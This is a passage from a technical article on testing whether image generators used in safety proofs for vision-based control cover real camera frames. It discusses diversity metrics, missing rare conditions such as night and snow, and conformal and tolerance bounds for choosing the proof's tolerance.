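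Splitting the real frames into two halves and scoring one against the other, with the same sample size as in the actual test, also gives a rough ceiling for the score. In the test with identical Gaussian distributions, recall was 0.67, so a generator that scores 0.65 under similar conditions may have little left to gain. Räisä and colleagues advise computing several suitable measures and checking whether they agree. If one generator scores higher on recall and the other on coverage, stray images or the many dimensions may be responsible, and the tester should return to projection distances.

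Comparing a generator's scores before and after a change can also show what the change makes worse. Naeem and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits, then restricted its latents to a magnitude of 1. Coverage fell from 0.411 to 0.291 while density hardly changed (0.208 to 0.205), so the restriction reduced variety without making the images more realistic. An engineer who plans to shrink the latent box before a proof could run the same check first.

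The individual results behind a score can be more useful than the score. The CADMA researchers generated 25,000 images with a StyleGAN-XL trained on CIFAR-10, and found that the real photographs with no generated image in their balls included old-style aircraft and roosters. For a taxi generator, such a list could be used to choose which camera frames to invert first with the solver, each at its recorded state.

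## Looking for missing and rare conditions

Suppose a tester measures projection distances for 10,000 real taxi frames, 9,800 taken by day and 200 at night. The first generator produces no images of the runway at night, so its distances are 0.3 for the day frames and 2.5 for the night frames. Its average distance is 0.34, and its recall at a tolerance of 1 is 98%. A second generator has a distance of 0.4 for every frame, so its recall at the same tolerance is 100%. A tester who compared only the averages would choose the first generator, because 0.34 is lower than 0.4.

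Scores based on the overlap between sets of images also give little warning of missing conditions. In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021), researchers generated 1,000 images of each handwritten digit, then replaced a growing share of the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. FID got worse as the share grew, but precision and recall did not change until all nine other digits were gone. In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (2024), Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues removed whole classes from a set of real ImageNet photographs. Recall reached only about 0.8 with every class present, so a recall of 0.8 could occur whether or not a condition is missing. Naeem's coverage score greatly overestimated the variety when few classes were left.

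### Why adversarial training leaves things out

A GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator's scores for the images it produces. If it produces no night images, no score directly penalizes it for leaving them out. Real night frames affect the generator only indirectly, by changing the discriminator.

*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) collects explanations for the resulting mode collapse. One is that some forms of GAN training come close to minimising the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence. With P for the real distribution, Q for the generated one and ω for a kind of image,

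KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(ω) log(Q(ω)/P(ω))

Suppose 90% of real frames show day and 10% show night. A generator that produces only day images has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. A generator that produces day and night in nearly the right proportions has an infinite divergence if 1% of its images are of a kind the camera never takes. Training that minimises this divergence therefore penalises impossible images far more than missing conditions. Swapping the two distributions reverses the penalties, and maximum likelihood training minimises that version.

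The discriminator's limited size also matters. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) describes an earlier theoretical result that, with a discriminator of size n, training can come within ε of the best possible value of its objective (ε here is not the tolerance) even if the generator makes only about n log n/ε² different images. These images need not be copies of training images, so checking for memorised images may not reveal the problem.

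Generators of very small images can also leave out conditions. Katz's adversarially trained taxi generator drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes. The supervised version avoided this by copying a larger GAN, but it cannot learn about a condition that the larger GAN leaves out.

### Counting what appears in the images

A direct test is to count how often each kind of object appears in real and generated images. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 training images. They then compared the average number of pixels each class filled in the two sets.

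A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets and lamps. Bau and colleagues also summarized the comparison in a single number, using the FID formula with pixel counts in place of features. Three bedroom generators scored 428.4, 85.2 and 22.6, from worst to best. Two random samples of real bedrooms scored 5.57 against each other, so even the best generator, StyleGAN, differed from the real images by more than sampling noise. StyleGAN generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

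The missing objects were absent from the pictures, not blurred or distorted. This makes the fault hard to spot by looking at generated images, because a church without people looks normal. Bau and colleagues found that the church generator left out people even though they are more common in the training images than some objects it did generate, such as fountains, so rarity does not fully explain the omissions. They suggest that GANs omit what is hard to generate. A tester should therefore check common but complicated conditions as well as rare ones.

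Rain and glare are conditions rather than objects, so counting them requires a condition classifier, and its errors can hide the absence of a condition from the generated images. Suppose 1% of real frames show glare and the generator never produces any. The classifier detects 90% of glare but also reports it in 2% of frames without any, so it reports glare in 2.9% of real frames and 2.0% of generated ones. With 10,000 images on each side, that gap is about four times the standard error, but with 1,000 it could easily be due to chance. The raw counts would also make it look as if the generator produces glare fairly often, so someone has to look at the flagged generated images to find out that none of them shows it.

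A condition with a low count in random samples may still be covered by the proof, because the verifier also examines latents that random sampling rarely picks. To check, the tester needs to take real frames that show the condition and search for the generated images nearest to them.

An exact search can determine whether a small generator can produce a given photograph. For larger generators, Bau and colleagues developed a method that splits the generator after its early layers and searches for an input to the later layers that reproduces the photograph. The later layers can make every image that the whole generator can, and usually more, so if they cannot reproduce a photograph, the whole generator cannot either. A good reproduction does not show that the whole generator can make the photograph, because the early layers may never produce the input it needs.

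The search was more than 99% accurate on images from the generator itself, so Bau and colleagues attribute large errors on photographs to the generator. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the search penalizes moving far from an encoder's first guess, and that penalty could itself enlarge the errors on real photographs.

The reconstructions also show what replaces a missing object. In one, a dining table with a white cloth came out looking like a bed with a white sheet. If the generator in a braking proof similarly replaced an unfamiliar obstacle with empty road, the proof would cover the empty road but not the obstacle.

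### Reporting distances by condition

Once each real frame has a condition label, the tester can report projection distances separately for each condition, with the worst at the top. An invented example for 10,000 taxi frames might look like this:

| Condition | Frames | Covered at a tolerance of 1 | Tolerance needed to cover 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, wet runway | 40 | 0% | 3.1 |
| Night, dry runway | 160 | 35% | 2.4 |
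| Low sun | 800 | 91% | 1.2 |
| Clear day | 9,000 | 99.5% | 0.7 |
| Snow | 0 | untested | unknown |

Overall coverage is 97.4%, close to the figure for clear days because 90% of the frames come from clear days. The last column shows the tolerance needed to keep each condition in the proof. Wet nights would need a tolerance about four times as large as clear days, and the verifier probably couldn't prove much with a tolerance that large. The engineer would do better to retrain the generator or exclude night operation from the claim.

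The table includes a row for snow, although nobody has collected any snow frames, because without that row a reader could mistake the others for the full list of conditions. Whether rare conditions appear in the test set depends on how many frames someone collects.

Putting the worst condition first can mislead the tester when there are many conditions and few frames of each, because a condition can score low by chance. Suppose a generator covers exactly 95% of frames in each of 20 conditions, and the tester has 20 frames of each. There is a 79% chance that at least one condition will have measured coverage of 85% or less. The tester should measure the apparent worst condition again on new frames before retraining the generator.

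Looking at the nearest generated images also helps. Because the taxi frames all have the same average brightness, a night frame may lie within the tolerance of a dull daytime one. The safety argument still works for that frame if the proof includes the margin. But the generator has not learned to produce night images, and other night frames, such as those with brighter runway lights, may lie much further away.

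### Looking for duplicates

The tests described so far need someone to name the conditions in advance. Arora and Zhang proposed a test of variety, based on the birthday paradox, that needs no list of conditions. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above one half. Similarly, if a generator makes N different images with equal probability, duplicates become likely after roughly √N draws.

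They generate a batch of images, have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and look at these pairs for near-duplicates. If batches of size M contain a duplicate about half the time, they estimate the number of distinct images at M². (For equally likely images, M²/1.39 is closer.)

For two GANs trained on faces, batches of about 400 were enough, which gives an estimate of 160,000 images, compared with more than 200,000 in the training set. A third GAN, trained together with an encoder, needed batches of 1,000, so its estimate was a million. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) summarizes a later version of the study, with estimates of 640,000 and a million. Doubling the batch size quadruples the estimate.

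Arora and Zhang also tested a GAN trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, one class at a time. For cars and frogs, 50 images were enough to find a duplicate, which suggests the GAN could produce about 2,500 distinct images of each, compared with the 6,000 photographs per class in CIFAR-10. In a rough experiment, the variety of generated faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theory would predict.

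The test can give a low estimate for a generator that produces a huge range of images. If one image accounts for 10% of the output and the rest is spread over billions of others, a batch of 20 will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang also could not get a clear result for variational autoencoders, because the faces were too blurry for people to tell whether two were the same.

Taxi frames of 8 by 16 pixels raise a similar problem. Many real frames would look like duplicates at that size, so the tester would need to run the same test on real frames for comparison. If the generator also takes the state as input, a simpler check is possible. The tester draws pairs of latents from the proof's latent box, generates both images at the same state, and measures how far apart they are. The tester then compares these distances with those between real frames taken at nearly the same state on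 different days. If the real pairs are typically 2 apart and the generated ones 0.05, the generator's range is too narrow to cover the real frames. Passing this check proves much less, because a generator can produce very varied daytime images and no night images.

### Later measurements on diffusion models

Diffusion models learn by removing noise added to real images, so every training image enters the training objective directly. This is a reason to expect them to miss fewer conditions than GANs do. However, a rare condition still contributes little to the objective, because it is averaged over all images.

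Dombrowski and colleagues measured the variety of such models with a relative of the birthday test. For each generated image, they find the most similar real training image and count how many different training images turn up. If a model draws evenly from a pool of s training images, n generated images should match about

s(1 − (1 − 1/s)ⁿ)

of them. They work backwards from the count to the most likely s. Networks that compare images make real data look less varied than it is, so they also run the test with real images and divide by that result.

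One of the paper's examples is a model that generates heart ultrasound videos, trained on 7,465 real ones. A set of 1,277 real test frames matched 1,159 different training videos, which corresponds to a pool of about 6,400 videos, or 86% of the training set. The synthetic frames matched only 692 different training videos, which corresponds to a pool of about 920, or 12.3%. (The paper gives the number of synthetic frames as 1,159, but 12.3% fits 1,277, the number of real frames.) After the correction, the model had learned about 14% of the training videos.

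They then generated 50,000 images with each of several ImageNet models. The last column below gives the corrected share of the training images.

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Coverage score | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM-256 | 26.09 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| DiT-XL/2-512 | 22.99 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| EDM-2-XS-512 | 3.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| EDM-2-XL-512 | 2.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

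No tested model scored better than 0.77. The two EDM models differ only slightly in the older scores, but the larger one covers a much bigger share of the training images. The models with the highest precision produce the least varied images.

These shares can be too high or too low, and they are not recall in the sense that a proof needs. The method sets no limit on distance, so a training image counts as learned if it is the closest match to some generated image, even when the two look quite different. The calculation also assumes that a model produces every image in its pool equally often. An image that it can produce but rarely does will probably not appear among 50,000 generated images, which makes the estimated pool too small. The score can even exceed 1, so it can't always be read as a share. When Dombrowski and colleagues gave a face model the features of real training images as an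 extra input, which clearly increased variety, its score rose from 0.23 to 1.51.

### Trading variety for image quality

Engineers often reduce a generator's variety on purpose. Suppose a generator's latents follow a standard normal distribution, and one of them orders the images from dark to bright. Dusk appears only when that latent is below −2, which happens in 2.3% of draws. Truncating the latent to between −2 and 2 removes every dusk image, though it keeps more than 95% of the usual output and may remove many flawed images, since the generator gets little training on extreme latents.

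Shrinking the latent box before a proof can also exclude rare conditions. Katz and colleagues checked recall after shrinking theirs, but losing a single rare view could have been too small a change to noticeably lower recall. The braking benchmark uses a much smaller box, which can contain dusk only if dusk lies at the very centre of the latent range.

Diffusion models use another method, called guidance. At each step, the model makes one prediction for the requested kind of image, c, and another without any request, u. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them:

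guided prediction = u + w(c − u)

With w = 1 this is c, and larger values of w push the image towards more typical examples. In an idealised version, guidance multiplies each image's probability by p^(w − 1), where p is the probability that the image fits the request. Suppose the request is for a runway, 10% of runway images are foggy, and p is 0.9 for a clear image and 0.5 for a foggy one. At w = 5, the share of foggy images falls from 10% to about 1%.

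Dombrowski and colleagues note that guidance often makes images too uniform. They did not measure the effect of guidance strength, but they did run each model with and without a requested class. For DiT-XL/2 at 256 pixels, removing the class lowered precision from 0.94 to 0.69 and raised recall from 0.34 to 0.76. For EDM-2-XL, both scores fell sharply, so removing the class does not always increase variety.

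In the idealised version, guidance makes fog rarer without removing it. But it also changes which image each noise pattern produces, and a proof covers only a bounded set of noise patterns. Coverage measured at w = 1 therefore does not apply to a proof about a generator with w = 5, and the tester has to measure coverage with the same guidance as the proof.

### The dispute over latents

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give another reason to remove latents, besides their lack of physical meaning. They argue that a GAN's latents exist to create variety, whereas verification requires knowing exactly which images a state leads to.

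Their generator improved on a GAN most in balancing a pole on a cart, one of four control tasks compared. The average width of the bounds on the safety margin fell from 0.963 with the GAN to 0.014 with their generator. With the GAN, the computed sets of reachable states stayed wide even when the starting states covered only 1% of the usual range in each direction, which suggests that the GAN's latents caused the width.

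Two features of the comparison favour the generator without latents. In the pole task and the other Gym tasks, the image depends only on the state, so there was no lighting or weather for latents to represent. The experiments therefore show how much unnecessary latents hurt, but they don't test cases where images of the same state differ. The two generators were also trained differently, one against a discriminator and the other to match real images pixel by pixel. Testing a GAN with its latents fixed would have separated the effect of the latents from the effect of the training method.

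Geng and colleagues also report that their images are closer to the real ones than the GAN's are, with mean squared errors 3.2 to 16.6 times lower. But they averaged the GAN's error over eight random latents, and coverage depends on the latent that gives the lowest error.

Akinwande and colleagues object that one image per state leaves out changes in the surroundings. Suppose a pixel on a lane marking has a brightness of 0.9 in sunshine and 0.5 under cloud, and the training images show each equally often. A generator trained to minimise squared error will draw it at 0.7, which is wrong in both kinds of weather.

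Their alternative, with the height of the sun as a latent in the colour braking benchmark, did not make verification hopeless. After 550 GPU-hours, they had proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. They had not yet analysed most of the rest. (They used a simpler perception network than the one in the released benchmark.)

What each design can cover follows partly from its inputs:

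| Generator | Variation it can represent at one state | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One image per state | None | Any change in light, weather or scenery |
| Sun height as the latent | Sun heights from 0 to 90 degrees in one simulated town | Night, rain, fog, a different compass direction of the sun |
| GAN with unnamed latents | Whatever the latents learned from the training images | Unknown until someone tests it |

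If nobody thought to include a worn lane marking or a dirty lens, the generator without latents and the one with a sun-height latent will both leave it out. A GAN with unnamed latents might include it if it was in the training images and wasn't lost during training. This is an advantage that neither side of the dispute gives much weight, but an engineer can't rely on it without running the tests above.

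Naming a latent doesn't guarantee that the generator handles the condition correctly, either. In Akinwande and colleagues' design, the sun's height can only rescale and shift whole layers of the picture, whose shapes depend on the state. Their equations imply that, at a fixed state, each pixel value is a quadratic function of sun height passed through a smooth squashing function. This works well for a scene that gradually brightens, but it can only roughly reproduce a sharp shadow that crosses a pixel as the sun rises.

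A physical latent, such as the sun's height, allows a stricter test. For a frame taken with the sun at 20 degrees, the tester can fix the latent at 20 instead of searching over all heights. If the full search finds the best match at 70 degrees, the frame still counts as covered by a proof over the whole range. But the latent does not match the sun's actual height in that frame, and a proof restricted to heights below 40 degrees might not cover it.

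### Driving world models and large image models

Driving world models generate camera video of traffic, usually from earlier frames and the car's actions. They could supply the rain, snow and unusual vehicles that small generators lack. A developer's clip of a convincing snowstorm shows only that the model can produce one snowstorm. A proof requires knowing what share of real snow frames are close to something the model can produce.

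Akinwande and colleagues cite a study in which failures found in a world model also occurred in real systems. This is evidence of precision, since the generated failures were realistic. But running the model can't reveal a failure that occurs only in conditions the model never generates.

Results from text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, are a reason for caution about large models in general. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. For each model, they trained a classifier only on 100,000 images it had generated, 500 for each of 200 ImageNet classes. When the prompt was just the class name, classifiers trained on images from newer models tended to do worse on real photographs, even though those images looked better and matched their prompts more closely.

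They found the same decline in object detection. A detector trained on real photographs had an average precision of 20.2 out of 100. Average precision fell to 11.9 when the detector was trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, and to 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image, released in 2025. Many of the weaker generative models had high density and low coverage, as Naeem defines them, so their images cluster around a small part of the real data.

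The reverse test gave much better results, with classifiers trained on real photographs recognising the generated images fairly well. Developers of a driving model might run a similar check by testing whether an existing detector finds the cars in generated video. Such a check measures precision, so a model whose output has very little variety can pass it.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues tried more detailed prompts, which a language model wrote by describing each real training image in two or three sentences. Coverage rose considerably, so the models could produce more variety than they did by default. But writing such prompts requires the real images, or at least knowing which conditions to ask for. A proof would also have to cover all the relevant prompts, just as it covers a box of latents.

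Prompts did little for fine texture. Many of these models first build an image in compressed form, then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and decoded real photographs with three of these systems, trained classifiers on the results, and tested them on unaltered photographs. Accuracy fell from 73% to about 70%. When they filtered the images to leave only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to about 37%. Every image such a model generates has to pass through the same decoder, so no prompt or latent may be able to restore the missing detail. (Some of the loss could come from the compression step, which the model does not use when it generates an image from a prompt.)

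These experiments used photographs of everyday objects, so they don't show how well a driving world model reproduces snow or glare. A tester could adapt the same design by training one detector on generated snow scenes and another on real ones. The tester would then compare them on real snow frames from drives not used to train either detector or the world model. If the detector trained on generated scenes does much worse, something in real snow is missing from the model's output. If it does equally well, the generated scenes contain enough to train that detector, but the tester would still have to measure projection distances for the proof.

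## Turning measured distances into a statistical bound

Projection distances describe frames already collected, but the proof has to hold for frames the camera has yet to take. Statistical methods can use the measured distances to choose the tolerance ε and bound how often a new frame will lie further than ε from the range.

### Ranking the distances

Suppose a tester has measured n distances and wants to predict the next one. The n + 1 distances are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent frames from one unchanging source meet this condition. If the distances are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new distance is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, whatever the distribution of distances.

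To limit the chance of a miss to α, the tester sorts the n distances from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 999 and α = 0.01, k is 990. The new distance exceeds the 990th smallest only if it is among the ten largest of all 1,000, which happens with probability 1%. Ties can only make a miss less likely.

This method is called split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents it mainly as a way to put an interval around a network's prediction, but it works for any score computed from each data point. Here the score is the projection distance, and the threshold becomes ε. The threshold is valid regardless of the generator's quality, but if the generator is poor, the threshold will be large and the verifier may be unable to prove anything.

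The sample size limits how small α can be. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets the threshold to infinity when α is below 1/(n + 1). With 999 frames, the lowest miss rate the tester can claim is 0.1%, using the largest distance as the threshold.

### Unlucky test sets

The 1% is an average over new frames and over all the test sets the tester might have collected. But the tester has only one test set, and its distances may happen to be small. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) similarly distinguishes the mean share of covered data, which the usual guarantee controls, from the lower tail of that share's distribution, which determines how often a test set gives low coverage.

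If the frames are independent and no distances tie, the share of future frames within the threshold follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With n = 999 and k = 990, its mean is 99% and its standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. The true miss rate is above 1% for about 46% of test sets and above 1.5% for about 7%.

Someone relying on a safety proof will usually want a stronger claim than an average, such as 95% confidence that the threshold covers at least 95% of future frames. The simplest threshold to use is the largest measured distance. Let q be the distance that 95% of all frames stay within. The largest of n independent distances is below q only if all n are, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 59, so the tester needs 59 frames. Covering 99.9% of frames with the same confidence takes 2,995 frames, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 5%.

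Statisticians call such a threshold a tolerance bound, where "tolerance" is unrelated to the distance ε. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces the idea to Wilks in 1941 and gives a rule for choosing a rank below the largest. For confidence 1 − δ, the tester may ignore the j largest distances if a binomial count with n trials and success probability α has at most a δ chance of being j or less. With 999 frames, a 1% miss rate and 95% confidence, j is 4, so the threshold is the 995th smallest distance instead of the 990th. For a 5% miss rate, 93 frames are enough to use the second largest distance. Ignoring the largest distance helps if one frame has a bad label, provided the tester fixes the rule before looking at the distances.

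Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the stronger claim for independent frames from a single distribution and explain that exchangeability alone is not enough. Shuffling recorded frames makes them exchangeable with one another, but not with the frames that the aircraft will record next month.

### Which frames the percentage refers to

Both kinds of bound apply to the whole mixture of states and conditions that the test frames came from, so the misses may all fall in one condition or near the runway's edge. Setting a separate threshold for each condition or region limits this but requires more frames. With ten conditions, each bound can fail with probability at most 0.5% if all ten are to hold with 95% confidence. Covering 95% of frames in each condition then takes 104 frames per condition instead of 59, or 1,040 in total. The regions cannot shrink to single points, however. Hulsman notes that,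 for numerical predictions, no method with finite intervals can guarantee the coverage rate at every exact input without further assumptions.

Deliberately collecting edge frames creates the opposite problem, because the test set then contains a higher proportion of them than the vehicle will meet. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that corrects this mismatch by weighting each data point. If edge frames are ten times as common in the test set as in service, each gets a tenth of the weight. The method needs these ratios to be accurate, and assumes that images taken at a given state vary in the same way in the test set as in service.

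### Distances from an imperfect search

The rank argument uses true projection distances, but a search for the nearest generated image may return only upper bounds on them. The result is still valid because using upper bounds cannot lower the 990th smallest distance, so a new frame's true distance is no more likely to exceed the reported 990th value than the true one.

But the threshold can be much larger than necessary. Suppose the true distances are all about 0.4, but descent gets stuck at 2.0 on 2% of the frames. About 20 of the 999 reported distances are then 2.0, including the 990th smallest. The verifier would have to prove safety with a margin five times as wide as necessary.

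The tester can fix this with little extra computation by searching again, with more restarts or an exact solver, on only the frames with the largest reported distances. Choosing these frames does not bias the result, because each new value is still an upper bound as long as the search stays within the latent box and uses the recorded state.

### From frames to a whole run

A proof about a closed loop applies to a run only if the generative model covers every frame in it. A taxi run of 320 steps, at one image per second and 5 metres per second, is 1.6 kilometres long. If the model misses 0.1% of frames, the expected number of misses per run is 0.32, so at most 32% of runs contain a miss. This is the union bound, which adds the probabilities of a miss at each step.

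The actual share of runs affected depends on how the misses cluster. It is exactly 32% if no run contains more than one miss, 27% if misses are independent, and only 0.1% if they all fall in runs where every frame is a miss. Without evidence about clustering, the tester has to assume 32%.

To keep the share of affected runs to 5%, the miss rate per frame must be at most 0.05/320, or about 0.016%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 19,200 independent frames. Since neighbouring frames are not independent, the tester would have to drive 19,200 times and use one randomly chosen frame from each run.

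It is far better to score each run by its largest projection distance. Each run then counts as a single measurement, and the arithmetic for 95% of frames applies to runs instead. With 95% confidence, the largest score from 59 independent runs is a threshold that at least 95% of future runs will stay within at every step. This bound holds however strongly the frames within a run are correlated. Geng and colleagues also compute one score per run, but theirs measures the gap between real and simulated trajectories.

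| Runs allowed to contain a miss | Independent frames needed | Independent runs needed | Frames in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 19,200 | 59 | 18,880 |
| 1% | about 95,900 | 299 | 95,680 |
| 0.1% | about 959,000 | 2,995 | 958,400 |

Both methods need almost the same number of searches, but scoring whole runs takes about 1/320 as much driving. The threshold is then the largest distance among all the frames, so a single bad frame can set the margin for the whole proof. The result applies only to runs of at most 320 steps, since longer runs have more chances of a miss.

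### What correlated frames cost

If a tester takes all 59 frames from a three-second clip and their distances are almost identical, the test set provides little more information than one frame. The confidence that the threshold covers 95% of future frames then falls from 95% to about 5%.

The average guarantee holds up better. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, prove that for a stationary sequence, whose statistics do not change over time, the probability of covering the next frame is at least

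1 − α − min over τ of ( τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ) )

Here β(τ) measures how strongly the frames before a gap of τ frames depend on those after it, and is zero if they are independent. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event.

If a camera records 20 frames a second and frames at least ten seconds apart are independent, then β(200) = 0. With 4,000 frames, the loss is at most 200/4,001, or about 5 percentage points, so a nominal 99% guarantee becomes 94%. Reducing the loss to 0.1 percentage points takes about 200,000 frames, or 2.8 hours of recording.

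*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) had already shown that the guarantee still holds for dependent data if it is weakened by an explicit penalty. According to Barber and Pananjady, that penalty is of order √(τ/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This would be about 22 points in the same example. They show that their own bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, because for some stationary sequences the loss of coverage is at least (1 − α)/4 times the bound.

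The dependence that matters is between distances, and it may be much weaker than the dependence between images. Two neighbouring frames can look nearly identical while sensor noise makes their small distances differ. But light and weather affect the distances for hours. If all frames from one day depend on each other, τ is at least a full day of recording, and ten days of data could lose up to 10 points. Recording more frames per day doesn't help, because τ grows as fast as n.

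Whole runs can also fail to be independent. If the claim is about taxiing at any time of year, 59 runs on one afternoon are not 59 independent runs. The tester would have to spread them over randomly chosen days.

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) deals with data that come in groups, where the new point belongs to a new group. In a coverage test, each drive could be a group. One of the paper's methods can give a useful result only with at least 4/α − 1 groups of at least that many points each. At α = 0.05, that means at least 79 drives with at least 79 frames each. The method produces intervals with both a lower and an upper limit, but a bound on projection distance needs only the upper limit, so fewer drives would probably be enough.

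### When the place, season or camera changes

Ranking summer frames cannot guarantee a miss rate for winter frames. Suppose 3% of winter frames show snow and have distances never seen in summer, while the other 97% are like summer frames. A threshold that misses 1% of summer frames would then miss about 4% of winter frames.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that, in general, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is 3% here. It also describes this distance as impractical to estimate without the distributions' densities. A tester with enough labelled winter frames to estimate it could use them to compute a new threshold instead.

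For gradual change, Barber and colleagues propose giving each test frame a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, for example less weight to older frames, and taking a weighted quantile of the distances. The loss is then at most

Σ wᵢ Vᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where Vᵢ is the total variation distance between the sequence of measured distances and the same sequence with frame i and the new frame swapped. If the frames are exchangeable after all, every Vᵢ is zero and nothing is lost. In their test on Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed near it.

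The weights reduce the effective sample size. If each frame gets 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the weights add up to less than 99 however many frames there are, so no finite threshold can support a miss rate of 1% or lower. The tester must also choose the weights without looking at the data, and the bound on the loss still depends on unknown distances Vᵢ.

After an abrupt change, such as a new camera, the old frames may provide almost no information about the new ones, and the tester has to start again with new runs. Retraining the controller can cause a less obvious change. The projection distances of recorded frames stay the same, but the new controller may steer the aircraft through different states, where the generator fits less well.

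### Test frames that influenced the generator

The rank argument assumes the generator is fixed before the test, so it does not apply to frames used for training or fine-tuning.

Choosing among finished generators is a milder problem. Suppose an engineer tests 20 generators on the same 59 frames and keeps the one with the smallest threshold. Each threshold has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the engineer is likely to pick one that is. To have 95% confidence in the chosen generator's threshold, the engineer must reduce each generator's chance of a low threshold to at most 0.25%, which takes 117 frames instead of 59. Alternatively, the engineer can choose a generator using the first 59 frames and test it on 59 new ones.

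The same applies to trying several latent boxes and keeping the one with the best result. Discarding a frame because its distance looks implausibly large is worse, since it removes the measurement that sets the threshold. The tester should check labels before computing any distances.

Leakage between neighbouring frames also weakens the guarantee. When a model is trained on the first part of a recording and tested on the rest, Barber and Pananjady add a second penalty for the dependence between the two parts. This penalty is small if the test part is much longer than the time over which the dependence lasts.

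### Conditions too rare to appear

A condition that occurs in 1 frame in 10,000 has a 74% chance (0.9999^3000) of being absent from 3,000 independent frames. The 2,995-frame bound remains correct, because it allows 0.1% of frames to be misses and this condition accounts for only 0.01%. But at one frame a second, the condition will occur about once every 2.8 hours of taxiing.

It takes about 30,000 independent frames to have a 95% chance of seeing the condition at all, and about 590,000 to expect 59 examples. Deliberately looking for the condition takes much less work, but someone has to think of it first.

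For conditions that nobody has thought of, the Good-Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much is missing. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The tester sorts n frames into kinds (such as "low sun, wet runway") and counts the kinds that appear exactly once:

probability that the next frame is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen once / n

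If six kinds appear exactly once among 3,000 frames, the estimated chance that the next frame is of a new kind is 6/3,000, or 0.2%. This works because each frame can be treated in turn as the next one, with the others already seen. It would be new only if no other frame is of the same kind, and the estimate is the share of frames for which this is true.

*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that such results apply to the total probability of everything unseen, and treats the probability of each unseen event as a separate problem. The 0.2% could all come from snow or be spread over a hundred conditions. For one condition chosen in advance and absent from 2,995 independent frames, the earlier calculation gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its probability, with 95% confidence.

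The estimate can also be far off. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen probability has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every distribution as the sample grows. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound for samples of size n, under which the unseen probability exceeds its average across samples by t or more with probability at most e^(−t²n). With 3,000 frames and 95% confidence, t is about 3 percentage points, many times the estimate of 0.2%.

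*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) gives an upper bound that works better for small probabilities. The tester goes through the last m frames in order and finds T, the share whose kind had not appeared in any earlier frame. With 95% confidence, the unseen probability is at most 2T + 8.6/m. If 3 of the last 1,500 frames were new when they arrived, the bound is about 1%.

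All these figures depend on how finely the tester sorts the frames. If the only kinds are day and night, neither is likely to appear just once, so the estimate is probably zero. If the tester records the exact position of every cloud, each frame is its own kind and the estimate is 100%.

Maurer uses distances between data points instead of named kinds. The share of recorded frames with no other frame within a distance r estimates the chance that a new frame will be further than r from all of them. For camera images, r has to be fairly large, because two 8 by 16 pixel pictures of an unchanged scene are already about 16σ apart if the sensor noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel. Ranking the projection distances is a more direct way to set ε, since it tests whether the generator can reproduce a new frame that resembles no earlier one.

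### Why no sample bounds the worst case

Suppose every possible frame at one airport has a projection distance below 0.5. A second airport is the same except that one frame in a million, perhaps when a landing light shines straight into the lens, has a distance of 10. A sample of 3,000 independent frames from the second airport has a 99.7% chance of containing no such frame, in which case it looks just like a sample from the first. Any method that uses only the sample and correctly gives a worst case below 10 for the first airport will therefore almost always give a worst case below 10 for the second, which is wrong.

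To bound the worst case, the tester needs an assumption about frames that nobody has taken. One option is to assume that images change smoothly with the state, and then to measure a dense grid of states. Hold the light and scenery fixed, and suppose that moving the vehicle by r changes the camera image by at most K r and the generated image, with its latent fixed, by at most L r. For any state s within r of a grid state s′, applying the triangle inequality twice gives

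distance at s ≤ distance at s′ + (K + L) r

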